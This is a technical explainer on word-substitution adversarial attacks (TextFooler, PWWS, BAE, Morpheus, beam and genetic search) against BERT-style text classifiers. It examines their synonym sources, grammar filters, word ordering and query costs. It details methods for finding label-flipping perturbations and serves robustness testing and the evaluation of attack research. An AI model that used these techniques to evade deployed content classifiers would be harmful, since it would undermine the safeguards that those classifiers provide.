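Counter-fitting does not separate a word's senses, since each word still has only one vector. In a film review in the appendix of Morris and colleagues' paper, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". Chiang and Lee list the 30 nearest neighbours of "sets" for a headline about a team that "Sets Launch Date" for a spaceflight. The list includes "defines" and "determines", but also "betting", "gambling", "toys" and the French word "jeu". Place names also have neighbours, and in one news story TextFooler changed the location of a group of arthritis patients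 from Singapore to Malaysia.

### How many neighbours, and how close

Jin and colleagues take up to 50 neighbours per word and require a cosine similarity above 0.7. They note that a longer list or a lower minimum gives more varied candidates but moves the altered text further from the original. They chose 50 and 0.7 by experiment to balance these effects.

Morris and colleagues, however, give TextFooler's minimum similarity as 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's version of the attack, the TextFooler paper gives 0.7 but the released code and some test results point to 0.5, which probably explains the discrepancy. The difference is large, since a minimum of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two vectors and 0.5 allows up to 60. Anyone who reimplements TextFooler from the paper will get a stricter attack than TextAttack's version, and probably a lower success rate.

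There is a second trap in comparing these numbers. Some attacks limit the distance between vectors instead of setting a minimum similarity. For vectors of length 1, the two are linked by

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018), which breeds altered texts over several generations, allows a squared distance of at most 0.5 between a word and its replacement. This is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, the figure Morris and colleagues give, so the limit is much stricter than TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity of 0.5.

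| Attack using counter-fitted vectors | Neighbours per word | Minimum cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 | 0.75 |
| A2T | 20 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 50 | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in TextAttack |
| Stricter TextFooler (Morris and colleagues) | 50 | 0.9 |

The last row is a version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built with a higher minimum word similarity, a stricter sentence-similarity test and a grammar checker. They then removed one constraint at a time to see which reduced the attack's success rate most. Removing the word-similarity minimum raised the success rate against BERT from 5.3% to 74.6% on Yelp reviews, from 13.9% to 87.1% on IMDB, and from 10.6% to 52.9% on MR. Removing the sentence-similarity test had a much smaller effect. Most of the label changes the search could find therefore depended on replacement words with a similarity below 0.9.

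Morris and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold by showing people pairs of words and asking whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Their threshold is therefore based on human judgement, unlike 0.5 and 0.7. But the raters saw the words without a sentence, so they couldn't judge whether a replacement suited a particular sense. The stricter attack still changed "clever bits" to "clever traits".

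### Masked language models

BERT was trained partly to fill in blanks, so an attacker can blank out a word and use BERT's most probable predictions as candidate replacements. The predictions depend on the rest of the sentence, which should help find words that match the sense of the original. But a word can fit the blank and still mean something different from the original. For example, "delicious" and "terrible" fit equally well in "The food was ___".

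The alternative is to leave the original word in place and use BERT's predictions for that position. The original word then influences the predictions, so they should be closer to it in meaning. Chiang and Lee compare the two methods on the word "private" in the spaceflight headline's phrase "Second Private Team". With the word hidden, BERT's top 30 predictions included "google", "facebook", "ukrainian" and "baltimore". With the word visible, they included "personal", "independent" and "billionaire", but also the antonym "public".

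Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack and CLARE hide the word being replaced and that BAE leaves it visible. But TextAttack's documentation describes BAE's method as masked token prediction, which suggests that BAE hides the word too. Testers can check the code of the version they are using.

BERT-Attack takes the 48 most probable words. CLARE uses DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of BERT, and keeps every word with a probability above 0.005, which is about 42 words on average. With a probability cut-off, the list can be short when only a few words fit, but those words still may not be synonyms.

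### HowNet and large language models

Zang and colleagues (2020) took candidates from HowNet, which describes word senses using basic units of meaning called sememes. A word qualifies if one of its senses has the same sememes as a sense of the original word. Two words can share sememes without being synonyms, because sememes are much coarser than word meanings. Matching on any sense can also produce a replacement for the wrong sense, as with "urge", unless the attack first determines which sense the sentence uses.

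An attacker can also give a large language model the whole sentence and ask for replacements that keep its meaning. Unlike the other sources, this method addresses both the word's sense and the sentence's meaning in one request. The model may still get either wrong, and its suggestions can vary with the wording of the request. Chiang and Lee's audit, described next, covered neither HowNet nor this method, so its figures don't apply to them.

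### How many candidates are true synonyms

Chiang and Lee began with a published collection of attacks on a BERT classifier trained on AG's News. In that collection, PWWS had succeeded on 4,140 texts, 57% of those it attacked, and had replaced 26,600 words in them. For each replaced word, they used the NLTK library to estimate which WordNet sense the original text used. They then sorted the replacements:

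- 20.2% were matched-sense synonyms.
- 75.4% were synonyms of another sense.
- 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense, or a noun made from a verb.

An appendix table gives a slightly different breakdown of the same 26,600 words, with 16.2% matched-sense synonyms and 73.2% from another sense. In both breakdowns, about four in five replacements were not matched-sense synonyms, even though PWWS draws on a synonym database. The matched-sense share was similar for three other types of classifier, at between 15.7% and 16.8%.

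For the other sources, Chiang and Lee looked at the candidates themselves. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in successful attacks on the same classifier and collected 30 candidates for each word from each source. The average list contained:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
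| Synonym of another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An attacker would have to go through four or five candidate lists from the counter-fitted vectors to find one synonym that matches the word's sense, and about 12 lists from BERT with the word hidden. Leaving the word visible to BERT helps, as supporters of this approach expected, but not by much.

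Even a perfect source would score low on matched-sense synonyms, because words can't be expected to have 30 of them. "Recommend", for example, has just one in the sense used in the review. A fairer measure would be the share of available synonyms that each source finds. The zero for antonyms is also less impressive than it looks, because Mrkšić and colleagues used WordNet's antonyms to push word vectors apart, and Chiang and Lee used WordNet's antonyms to check the result.

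Chiang and Lee also sorted the replacements that ended up in successful attacks. These are the figures for the BERT classifier on AG's News, with PWWS as the appendix counts it:

| Attack | Matched sense | Another sense | Another form | Antonym | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |
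| Stricter TextFooler | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 0% | 42.9% |

TextFooler's final replacements had almost the same make-up as its candidate lists. Matched-sense synonyms were 0.7% of the candidates (0.22 of 30) and 0.8% of the final replacements, and synonyms of another sense were 3.4% and 3.3%. The comparison is rough because TextFooler itself draws on 50 neighbours instead of 30, but it suggests that the filters between the candidate list and the finished text did little to favour true synonyms. Chiang and Lee's separate tests of similarity filters support this.

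Matched-sense synonyms make up a larger share of replacements in the stricter TextFooler, but the largest increase is in other forms of the same word. A word's closest neighbours are often its own inflections, so a higher minimum similarity favours them. Many of these swaps are ungrammatical, and the attack's grammar checker missed most of the wrong verb forms in Chiang and Lee's test.

### Fair replacements outside WordNet

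All these counts use WordNet as the standard. Chiang and Lee accept that WordNet contains a few errors, and that even a matched-sense synonym may not suit the words around it. But they still require a valid replacement to be at least a WordNet synonym.

That seems too strict. "Endorse" is in neither of the synonym sets they give for "recommend", yet "I highly endorse it" reads at least as naturally as "I highly commend it". In the spaceflight headline, BERT suggested "announces" for "sets". The two verbs aren't synonyms, but with a launch date as the object they tell the reader much the same thing, and later in the story the team "officially announced" the date. A replacement needs to preserve the meaning of one sentence, whereas a thesaurus lists words that are interchangeable more generally.

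The choice of standard also puts the counter-fitted vectors at some disadvantage, because Mrkšić and colleagues took their synonyms from the Paraphrase Database and deliberately left out WordNet's. Some of the "anything else" candidates may be pairs on which the two resources disagree. Errors in estimating a word's sense also matter, especially for PWWS. If the software picks the wrong sense of "recommend", it will count "commend" as a mismatch and "urge" as a match.

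So the share of fair replacements is probably higher than the audit's figures, particularly for TextFooler, where nine in ten replacements fell into "anything else". But it is hard to believe that most of those nine were fair. Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful attacks in the collection, to avoid picking examples that suited their argument. In the first, TextFooler changed "Unions representing workers" to "Syndicates portrayal worker" and "stricken parent firm" to "bereaved parenting corporations".

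Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the "anything else" group, so their audit doesn't show how many of those words were acceptable in context. A tester can estimate this fairly easily for a particular attack by showing a few readers a random sample of about a hundred replacements, each in its original sentence, and asking whether the sentence still means the same.

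## Matching the grammatical form of the original word

Suppose an attack replaces "wastes" with "squander" in the review "A dull script wastes two gifted actors". The meaning is right, but "A dull script squander two gifted actors" is ungrammatical. If the classifier then changes its label, a tester can't tell whether the new word or the broken grammar caused the change. An attack can avoid this by discarding candidates in the wrong grammatical form or by converting them to the right one.

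### Filtering by part of speech

The simplest filter compares part-of-speech tags, which can catch some gross errors. Chiang and Lee list no such filter for PWWS, which turned the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" into "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Bailiwick" can replace "study" only when "study" is a noun meaning a field of knowledge. In the headline it is a verb, so a tag filter should have rejected the substitution.

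Jin and colleagues write that TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, but both the original code and TextAttack's version let nouns and verbs replace each other. When a user asked about this exception on GitHub, a developer replied that there had been no time to design a finer rule for the experiments, and that a good rule would need to allow some of these swaps, such as the "-ing" form of a verb in place of a noun.

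Letting nouns and verbs replace each other is reasonable in some cases, since "acting" can often replace "performance". But the exception works in both directions and covers every form of a verb, which probably explains why TextFooler replaced "biking" with "motorcycle". A rule that let "-ing" forms replace nouns, but not the reverse, would keep the good swaps and block this one.

### Coarse and fine tags

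Even without the exception, TextAttack's filter would miss most inflection errors because its default tags are too coarse. They are universal tags, a short list of categories such as NOUN, VERB and ADJ. According to *Universal POS tags*, part of Universal Dependencies' guidelines for annotating grammar in many languages, such tags mark only a word's core category, and separate features mark its other grammatical properties.

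Every verb form of "squander" therefore has the tag VERB. The Penn Treebank tags, a finer set for English, separate them:

| Penn tag | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VB | Base form | The script can squander its actors |
| VBP | Present, except third-person singular | Scripts squander their actors |
| VBZ | Third-person singular present | The script squanders its actors |
| VBD | Past | The script squandered its actors |
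| VBN | Past participle | The script has squandered its actors |
| VBG | "-ing" form | The script is squandering its actors |

"Wastes" in the invented review is tagged VBZ (a third-person singular present verb), so a filter that required the same Penn tag would keep "squanders" and reject the other forms. It would also reject "testify" as a replacement for "shows", which the coarse filter accepts because both are verbs. Morris and colleagues reproduce a case in which TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". The stricter filter should reject this change too, because "grating" and "grates" have different Penn tags whether they are tagged as nouns or verbs.

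Penn tags don't distinguish every grammatical form. "Am" and "are" are both tagged VBP, and "was" and "were" are both tagged VBD. The filter also depends on the tagger. TextAttack's filter tags each candidate in its new position, together with up to four words before it and three after. Taggers rely partly on neighbouring words, so they may give an ill-fitting candidate the tag normally found in that position.

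A tester who uses TextAttack with the Flair tagger can switch to finer tags by changing one setting, but this also disables the exception for nouns and verbs, because the code checks for the coarse labels NOUN and VERB.

### From word to lemma and back

Strict filtering throws away good synonyms that happen to be in the wrong form. This matters most when the candidates come from a thesaurus, which lists words in their dictionary form. A thesaurus gives "squander" rather than "squanders", so a fine-tag filter would reject nearly every replacement it offers for "wastes". The alternative is to convert the word:

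1. Tag "wastes" in its sentence. Here it is a third-person singular verb, but in "toxic wastes" it would be a plural noun.
2. Reduce it to its lemma, "waste".
3. Look up synonyms of the verb "waste" and choose "squander".
4. Put "squander" into the form recorded in the first step, which gives "squanders".

The HowNet attack described in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) replaces only content words, and each replacement must have the same part of speech as the original. The attack reduces words to their lemmas to find more replacements, then restores the inflection to avoid grammatical errors. The paper covers these last two steps in a single sentence and doesn't name any software.

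Their results are consistent with a benefit from restoring the inflection. On SST-2, with BERT as the target, the HowNet attack and PWWS both changed about 8% of the words, but grammatical errors rose by 2.0% with the HowNet attack and 4.1% with PWWS. On SNLI, both changed about 12% of the words, and the increases were proportionally closer, at 10.1% and 11.7%. The attacks also differ in their source of replacements and their search method, so the inflection step may account for only part of the gap.

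LemmInflect, a Python library for English, can do both conversions. It lists a word's possible lemmas by part of speech and a lemma's inflections by Penn tag, so an attack can look up the VBZ form of "squander", which is "squanders". A lemma can have more than one form for the same tag, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt".

TextAttack uses LemmInflect for a different purpose, in a component that replaces words with their other inflections. A comment in the code describes a bug in this component, which expected fine tags after the tagger had started to return coarse ones. As a result, the component found no candidates for ordinary words and gave no warning. An attack using an affected version would have made almost any model look robust to changes of inflection.

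### Errors that correct inflection leaves

A replacement in the right form can still clash with the words around it. The easiest clash to fix is with a preceding "a" or "an". If "uninspired" replaces "dull" in the invented review, the result is "A uninspired script". TextFooler can't repair this, because its list of stop words includes "a" and "an". A short rule applied after each replacement would fix it.

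Agreement is harder to preserve. Replacing "clothing" with "clothes" in "The clothing was lavish" also requires changing "was" to "were". Restoring the original inflection doesn't help, because "clothes" has no singular form. Similarly, "three suggestions" can't become "three advices", because "advice" has no ordinary plural.

Many verbs require a particular preposition, so "accuse a director of laziness" is grammatical but "blame a director of laziness" isn't. Correcting "testify" to "testifies" in the sentence about the ransom money would give "One man testifies the ransom money to the other." The verb would then agree with "man", but "testify" doesn't take that kind of object and has the wrong meaning here.

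Fixed phrases are probably the hardest to handle by rule. In "The film wastes no time," replacing "wastes" with "squanders" uses a close synonym in the right form, but few people would write the result. A language model can help detect such improbable phrases. According to Chiang and Lee, the genetic attack uses a language model as its grammar check.

### What a grammar checker finds

Morris and colleagues checked for grammatical errors by running LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading tool, on each original text and its altered version. The tool combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. It detected more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

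The genetic attack's texts were all IMDB reviews. TextFooler's figure on IMDB was 52.8%, so the gap is slightly larger on matching data. The language model may explain some of the gap, but the genetic attack also uses fewer neighbours and sets a higher minimum similarity.

Across 3,115 altered texts from both attacks, some kinds of error became at least ten times as common:

| Error | Original texts | Altered texts | Example |
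|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after words such as "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares" |
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| Pronoun followed directly by an "-ing" form | 3 | 112 | "we wanting" |
| Third-person singular verb after words such as "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does" |
| Noun where a verb should follow a pronoun | 6 | 73 | "it game" |
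| Verb missing or misspelled after words such as "can" | 4 | 46 | "we can appreciative it" |

Together, these seven kinds of error rose from 67 to 1,054. Most of them involve a word that clashes with its neighbour, which a coarse tag filter would probably miss. An error such as "they does" can also get past TextFooler's stop-word list, because the list includes "don't" and "doesn't" but not "do".

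TextFooler added errors to 61.2% of its Yelp texts but 28.3% of its MR texts. Yelp reviews are much longer, so an attack has to change more words and is more likely to introduce an error. MR's texts are also in lower case and already split into words and punctuation marks, which Morris and colleagues say makes some of them hard for LanguageTool to parse. The MR figure may therefore be too low.

Chiang and Lee's test of the checker suggests that the other figures may also be too low. They took 1,039 texts from AG's News in which LanguageTool reported no errors, then put the verbs into the wrong form. They changed third-person singular verbs to base forms, past-tense verbs to "-ing" forms, and all other verbs to third-person singular. This changed 4.37 verbs per text on average, but LanguageTool detected only 0.97 errors. It detected none in their printed examples, which include "IBM to hires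 even more new workers".

If each reported error corresponds to a different verb, LanguageTool caught about 22% of the changes. Chiang and Lee's claim that their rules always make a sentence ungrammatical may be slightly too strong for news texts, which begin with headlines. Their rules would change "Shares fell sharply" to "Shares falling sharply", which is acceptable as a headline. Such cases are unlikely to account for most of the errors LanguageTool missed.

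This weakness also affects the stricter TextFooler, which uses LanguageTool to reject altered texts with new errors. Morris and colleagues report that 0% of its texts contain added errors, but they measured this with the same checker. When they removed the grammar check, the attack's success rate rose by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Given Chiang and Lee's test, it is more likely that the checker missed many ungrammatical candidates than that there were few to catch.

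People are a better check on grammar if they are asked a clear question. Jin and colleagues asked judges to rate the grammar of original and altered texts, in mixed order, from 1 to 5. Morris and colleagues recommend showing both versions together and asking whether the changes introduced any errors, which avoids counting mistakes already in the original against the attack.

### Why strict thresholds favour wrong inflections

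Raising the minimum cosine similarity tends to remove synonyms before other forms of the original word, because those forms are often its closest neighbours. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates matched-sense synonyms from other forms of the same word. On their scale, a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 (assuming equal numbers of both kinds). Cosine similarity scored 0.433, worse than random.

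The other checks do little to stop an attack from replacing a word with another form of the same word. Sentence-encoder similarity barely drops, since the original word and its replacement share a lemma. In one of Chiang and Lee's examples, the stricter version of TextFooler changed "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed". The vectors of the two words were similar enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. The part-of-speech filter allows a verb to replace a noun, and LanguageTool evidently found no new error. In the same news story, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted".

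A synonym-substitution attack can avoid replacing a word with another form of itself by discarding any candidate that shares the word's lemma. Checking this with LemmInflect takes little compute. The reported success rate would probably fall, because so many of the stricter attack's replacements were other forms of the original word.

### Attacks that change only the inflection

In *It's Morphin' Time!*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) attacked models by changing only the inflections of words. They wanted to test how well models handle the English of second-language and dialect speakers, who often use inflections differently from standard English. Their attack, Morpheus, works through a text one word at a time. For each noun, verb or adjective, it uses LemmInflect to list the other inflections with the same coarse part-of-speech tag, then picks the one that increases the target model's loss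 most. It keeps each change and stops once the model's answer is completely wrong. If it reaches the end without success, it tries again in reverse order. Most words have fewer than five inflections, so the attack needs few queries per word.

In one example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" A BERT model correctly answered "2018" to the original question but gave no answer to the altered one. "Are" is normal with "team" in British English, but "schedule" and "returned" are wrong here in any standard variety of English.

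Tan and colleagues tested question-answering models on SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. Version 2.0 also includes questions with no answer, but the question-answering scores below are for answerable questions only. The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and English-to-French translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

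| Target model | Original text | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Transformer-big, translation | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

The first model handled random inflections well, so most of its drop in performance under Morpheus came from the search for the most damaging inflections. The second had learned that some questions have no answer, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it was too quick to treat questions as unanswerable when the grammar was wrong.

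The translation scores are harder to interpret. If "struck" becomes "strikes", a good French translation should change tense too, which lowers its overlap with the original reference translation. But the model did mistranslate some of the altered sentences. After Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and "Fox News" to "Foxes News" in a report about an air strike in Syria, the model produced a sentence about Nicolas Sarkozy visiting the Congo.

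Tan and colleagues then asked people to judge altered texts that had caused large drops in score. Native speakers of American English gave these ratings for the altered questions:

- In 11.6% of ratings, a native speaker could have written the question.
- In 42.8%, an experienced second-language speaker could have.
- In 31.8%, a beginner could have.
- In 13.8%, no human would have.

Raters judged the altered question at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original in 84% of their ratings, but the texts would look suspicious in many settings. Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the texts that raters found implausible. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt the model most, which aren't necessarily those that real learners make. The random inflections aren't modelled on learners' errors either, so neither column gives a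 good estimate of how the models would perform for such speakers.

Some changes of inflection keep a sentence grammatical. For example, the stricter TextFooler changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review. The new sentence isn't strictly a paraphrase, because it refers to more than one film, but it is still negative, so the classifier's new label was wrong.

Changing only a word's inflection rarely preserves both meaning and grammar. If the new form fits the sentence, it has usually changed the number or tense, and so part of the meaning. If it doesn't fit, as in "i can't compares", the meaning is still clear but the grammar is wrong. There are a few exceptions, such as "the team are".

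Changing a word's inflection rarely matters for sentiment, but in textual entailment, changing a noun from singular to plural can change the correct label. "A boy is holding a balloon" entails that a child has a balloon, but not that a child has balloons. A tester should therefore report successful attacks that depend only on inflection separately from those that use synonyms, and check the correct label whenever number or tense could affect it.

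### Other languages

Richly inflected languages make the agreement problem much worse. In Russian, "a good film" is "khoroshiy film". The common synonym "kartina" is feminine, so the adjective has to change too, giving "khoroshaya kartina". A past-tense verb would also need a feminine ending. An attack that replaces one word at a time can't make these changes, so it would have to use only synonyms of the same gender or correct the rest of the sentence afterwards. TextAttack's filter can use a Russian tagger, and taggers for many other languages through the Stanza library, but with coarse tags it wouldn't check gender or case.

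Chinese words don't inflect for tense or number, so there is no ending to restore. But written Chinese has no spaces between words, so *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) first splits each text into words with a tool called Jieba, to avoid replacing only part of a longer word. Its constraints cover stop words, repeated changes and sentence similarity, but not part of speech. A Chinese version of TextAttack's tag filter, hosted on the code-sharing platform OpenI, checks Jieba's part-of-speech tags and keeps the exception for nouns and verbs.

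Synonyms read unnaturally even in Chinese, which has no inflection. Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts from each attack, and for sentiment classification they gave synonyms from HowNet the lowest scores for fluency and for keeping the original label. Replacement characters that sound the same as the originals scored highest on both. Typing a character that sounds like the intended one is a common mistake in Chinese, as wrong verb endings are among learners of English.

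## Deciding which word to change first and when to stop

After ranking the words and finding usable replacements for them, an attack must find a combination that changes the label. Most attacks search greedily, making whichever change looks best at each step and never undoing it.

### TextFooler's loop

TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word that isn't a stop word. Jin and colleagues describe the following steps for each word:

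1. Put each candidate into the current text in turn, and discard those that fail the part-of-speech or sentence-similarity test.
2. Query the target model with each remaining version.
3. If any version changes the label, keep the one most similar to the original text and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the version that lowers the probability of the correct label most and go on to the next word. If no candidate lowers it, leave the word as it was.

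The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "A dull script wastes two gifted actors" a 0.94 probability of being negative, and deletion ranks "wastes" first and "dull" second. Replacing "wastes" with "squanders" lowers this probability to 0.68, further than any other candidate does. The label is still "negative", so TextFooler keeps "squanders" and moves on to "dull". Replacing "dull" with "drab" lowers the probability to 0.41, which makes "positive" the more likely label. The attack then stops with two of the seven words changed, leaving "A drab script squanders two gifted actors".

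At the last step, TextFooler chooses among the candidates that change the label by how similar they keep the text to the original, not by how far they lower P(negative). If "quiet" had lowered P(negative) to 0.30, both "quiet" and "drab" would have changed the label, and TextFooler would have picked the one that kept the text more similar, presumably "drab".

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes often leaves the model with little confidence in the wrong label. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Nine succeeded, and in seven of those the classifier gave the wrong label a probability between 50% and 66%. For most of the original texts, it had given the correct label a probability above 99%.

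To measure how far the classifier's confidence can fall, a tester needs a different stopping rule. One option is to allow a fixed number of substitutions, choose the one that lowers confidence most at each step, and record the final probability.

### How PWWS orders the words

TextFooler tests candidates for "dull" with "squanders" already in place. PWWS instead chooses all its replacements, and the order in which to make them, from the original text. For each word, Ren and colleagues find the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most when nothing else changes. Call that drop ΔP. They also compute the word's saliency S, the drop when an unknown word takes its place. PWWS then changes the words in descending order of

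H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ

where

softmax(S)ᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂) + … + exp(Sₙ)]

Softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that "wastes" and "dull" in the invented review have saliencies of 0.48 and 0.23, and that the other five words have saliencies near 0. Suppose also that replacing only "wastes" with "squanders" lowers P(negative) by 0.26, and replacing only "dull" with "drab" lowers it by 0.36.

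| Word | S | exp(S) | Weight | ΔP | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wastes | 0.48 | 1.616 | 0.205 | 0.26 | 0.053 |
| dull | 0.23 | 1.259 | 0.160 | 0.36 | 0.058 |
| each other word | 0 | 1 | 0.127 | near 0 | near 0 |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 7.875, gives the weights in the fourth column. "Dull" has the higher H, so PWWS changes it first, although "wastes" has about twice its saliency. Replacing "dull" with "drab" lowers P(negative) to 0.58, and then replacing "wastes" with "squanders" lowers it to 0.41.

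Both attacks end with the same text here, but the order would have mattered if the model had been less sure of the original. From a starting probability of 0.80, "drab" alone would have been enough to change the prediction (0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44), but "squanders" alone would not (0.80 − 0.26 = 0.54), so PWWS would have needed one change and TextFooler two.

Saliency has little influence on H because softmax compresses the differences. The ratio of two words' weights is exp(Sᵢ − Sⱼ). Each saliency is the original probability minus another probability, so the difference between two saliencies is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. One weight can therefore be at most e (about 2.72) times another. In the example, the ratio is only 1.28.

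The drops in probability have no such limit. A drop of 0.40, for example, is 20 times as large as a drop of 0.02. The drop therefore usually decides the order, and saliency matters mainly when two drops are similar. Multiplying the raw saliencies by the drops would have put "wastes" first, with 0.125 against 0.083. Yoo and colleagues' summary of PWWS leaves out the softmax, so an implementation based on that summary could order the words differently.

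TextAttack's version of PWWS omits the swaps of names and numbers, because these require the whole dataset and its correct labels. It also skips stop words and changes each word at most once. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those in the original paper.

### How much the order matters

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler ways of ordering the words. One target was a word-CNN, an older type of neural network that detects short patterns of words. It classified 86.55% of IMDB reviews correctly before the attack. The three attacks below replaced each word with the synonym that caused the largest drop in the correct label's probability, and continued until the label changed.

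| Order | After-attack accuracy | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order | 10.00% | 15.06% |
| Saliency | 9.64% | 14.38% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 3.81% |

Replacing words in order of saliency was barely more effective than working through the text from left to right. Across the six combinations of dataset and target model, saliency order left the classifier with lower accuracy than left-to-right order in three, the same accuracy in one and higher accuracy in two. Left-to-right order had its largest advantage on AG's News with a character-level network, where it reduced accuracy to 58.50%, compared with 62.45% for saliency order. PWWS produced the lowest accuracy and replaced the fewest words in all six combinations.

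Saliency order probably does poorly because it ignores whether a word has a useful replacement, while PWWS puts words without one near the end of its order. But part of PWWS's lead may come from its candidate replacements. It can also swap names and numbers, while Ren and colleagues mention only WordNet synonyms for the other attacks.

Ranking made a much larger difference when Jin and colleagues compared it with random choice, because they fixed the number of changes. In this test, a poor order leads to more replacements instead. The IMDB reviews here average about 326 words, so a replacement rate of 15.06% is about 49 words and 3.81% is about 12.

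Limiting the number of changes makes the difference in success rates between saliency order and PWWS much larger. In *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, Yang, Liu and colleagues allowed at most 20 replacements per text. Against a word-CNN on IMDB, saliency order succeeded on 38.9% of reviews and PWWS on 90.6%. Without a limit, the success rates were about 89% and 94%, based on Ren and colleagues' figures. The size of the effect depends on the target, since against another network on IMDB, with the 20-replacement limit, saliency order succeeded on 81.7% of reviews and PWWS on 97.1%.

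In Ren and colleagues' tests, random order is a weaker comparison than reading order because the random attack also picked each synonym at random. It left the word-CNN at 45.36% accuracy, compared with 10.00% for reading order. Most of that gap probably comes from choosing better synonyms, since neither order uses any information about which words matter.

### Why a fixed order can fail

Following a ranking means changing word 1, then words 1 and 2, then words 1, 2 and 3. Yang and colleagues point out that changing words 1 and 3 sometimes succeeds where changing all three doesn't. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.94 for the correct one of two labels, and the best replacements have these effects:

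| Words changed | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.62 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.47 |

An attack that follows the ranking tests the first three combinations but not the fourth. Changing word 2 helps at first, but it weakens the effect of changing word 3. TextFooler would go wrong here because it accepts any change that lowers the probability. PWWS is more exposed to this problem because it makes every planned change, even if earlier replacements cause that change to raise the probability.

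The ranking can also change as the text changes. *PARSE* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) ranked the words of 500 texts by replacing each one with an unknown word, then deleted the lowest-ranked word from each text and ranked the rest again. On average across three types of classifier, 45.5% of words changed position in MR texts and 72.4% in Yelp reviews.

Those percentages understate how reliable the rankings are. Many words in a long review score close to zero, so a tiny change in the model's output can reorder them without affecting which words an attack should try first. Zhan and colleagues found that the words that changed position formed short runs, which suggests that most swaps were between words of similar importance.

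### Searches that consider more combinations

Yang and colleagues solve this by reassessing which word to change next after each replacement. They first find the best replacement for every word in the original text and make the most effective one. They then try adding each of the others to the altered text, keep the best pair, and continue in the same way. In the table above, this search would compare adding word 2 with adding word 3 and choose word 3.

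To test the order separately from their other changes, they built a version that uses only WordNet and replaces single words. With the same limit of 20 changes, its success rate was 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points higher than that of PWWS in all seven comparisons, and it always changed fewer words. Against the word-CNN on IMDB, it succeeded on 95.6% of reviews with an average of 4.5 changes, while PWWS succeeded on 90.6% with 5.9.

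At every step, a full greedy search tries every candidate for every word it hasn't changed yet. Beam search does the same but keeps several altered texts at each step instead of one. With a beam width of 8, it continues from the eight texts with the lowest probability of the correct label. A text that is third best after one change can therefore still lead to the best text after two.

Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, which Yoo and colleagues set at 60. Each round, it picks pairs of texts, favouring those with a lower probability of the correct label, and combines each pair by taking every word from one text or the other. It then replaces another word in each new text. If one version of the invented review contains "squanders" and another contains "drab", their combination could contain both and change the label.

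Particle-swarm search also keeps a population, but it mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and the best text in the whole population. Yoo and colleagues note that the original code for both methods could combine texts without checking the results against the constraints. They added the checks so that every search had to meet the same constraints.

PARSE is a compromise between following a ranking and searching the whole text. When part of the ranking changes after the deletion test, PARSE groups the words in that part and tries combinations of their replacements. It handles the other words one at a time.

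### What the extra searching costs

The invented review shows how quickly the query counts diverge. Suppose it has five content words with ten usable candidates each, and the attack succeeds after two changes. The counts below exclude the query for the original text.

| Search | How the queries add up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 7 deletions + 10 + 10 candidates | 27 |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 candidates + 4 pairs | 54 |
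| PWWS | 7 saliencies + 50 candidates + 1 pair | 58 |
| Full greedy | 50 + 40 candidates | 90 |
| Beam, width 8 | 50 + up to 8 × 40 candidates | up to 370 |

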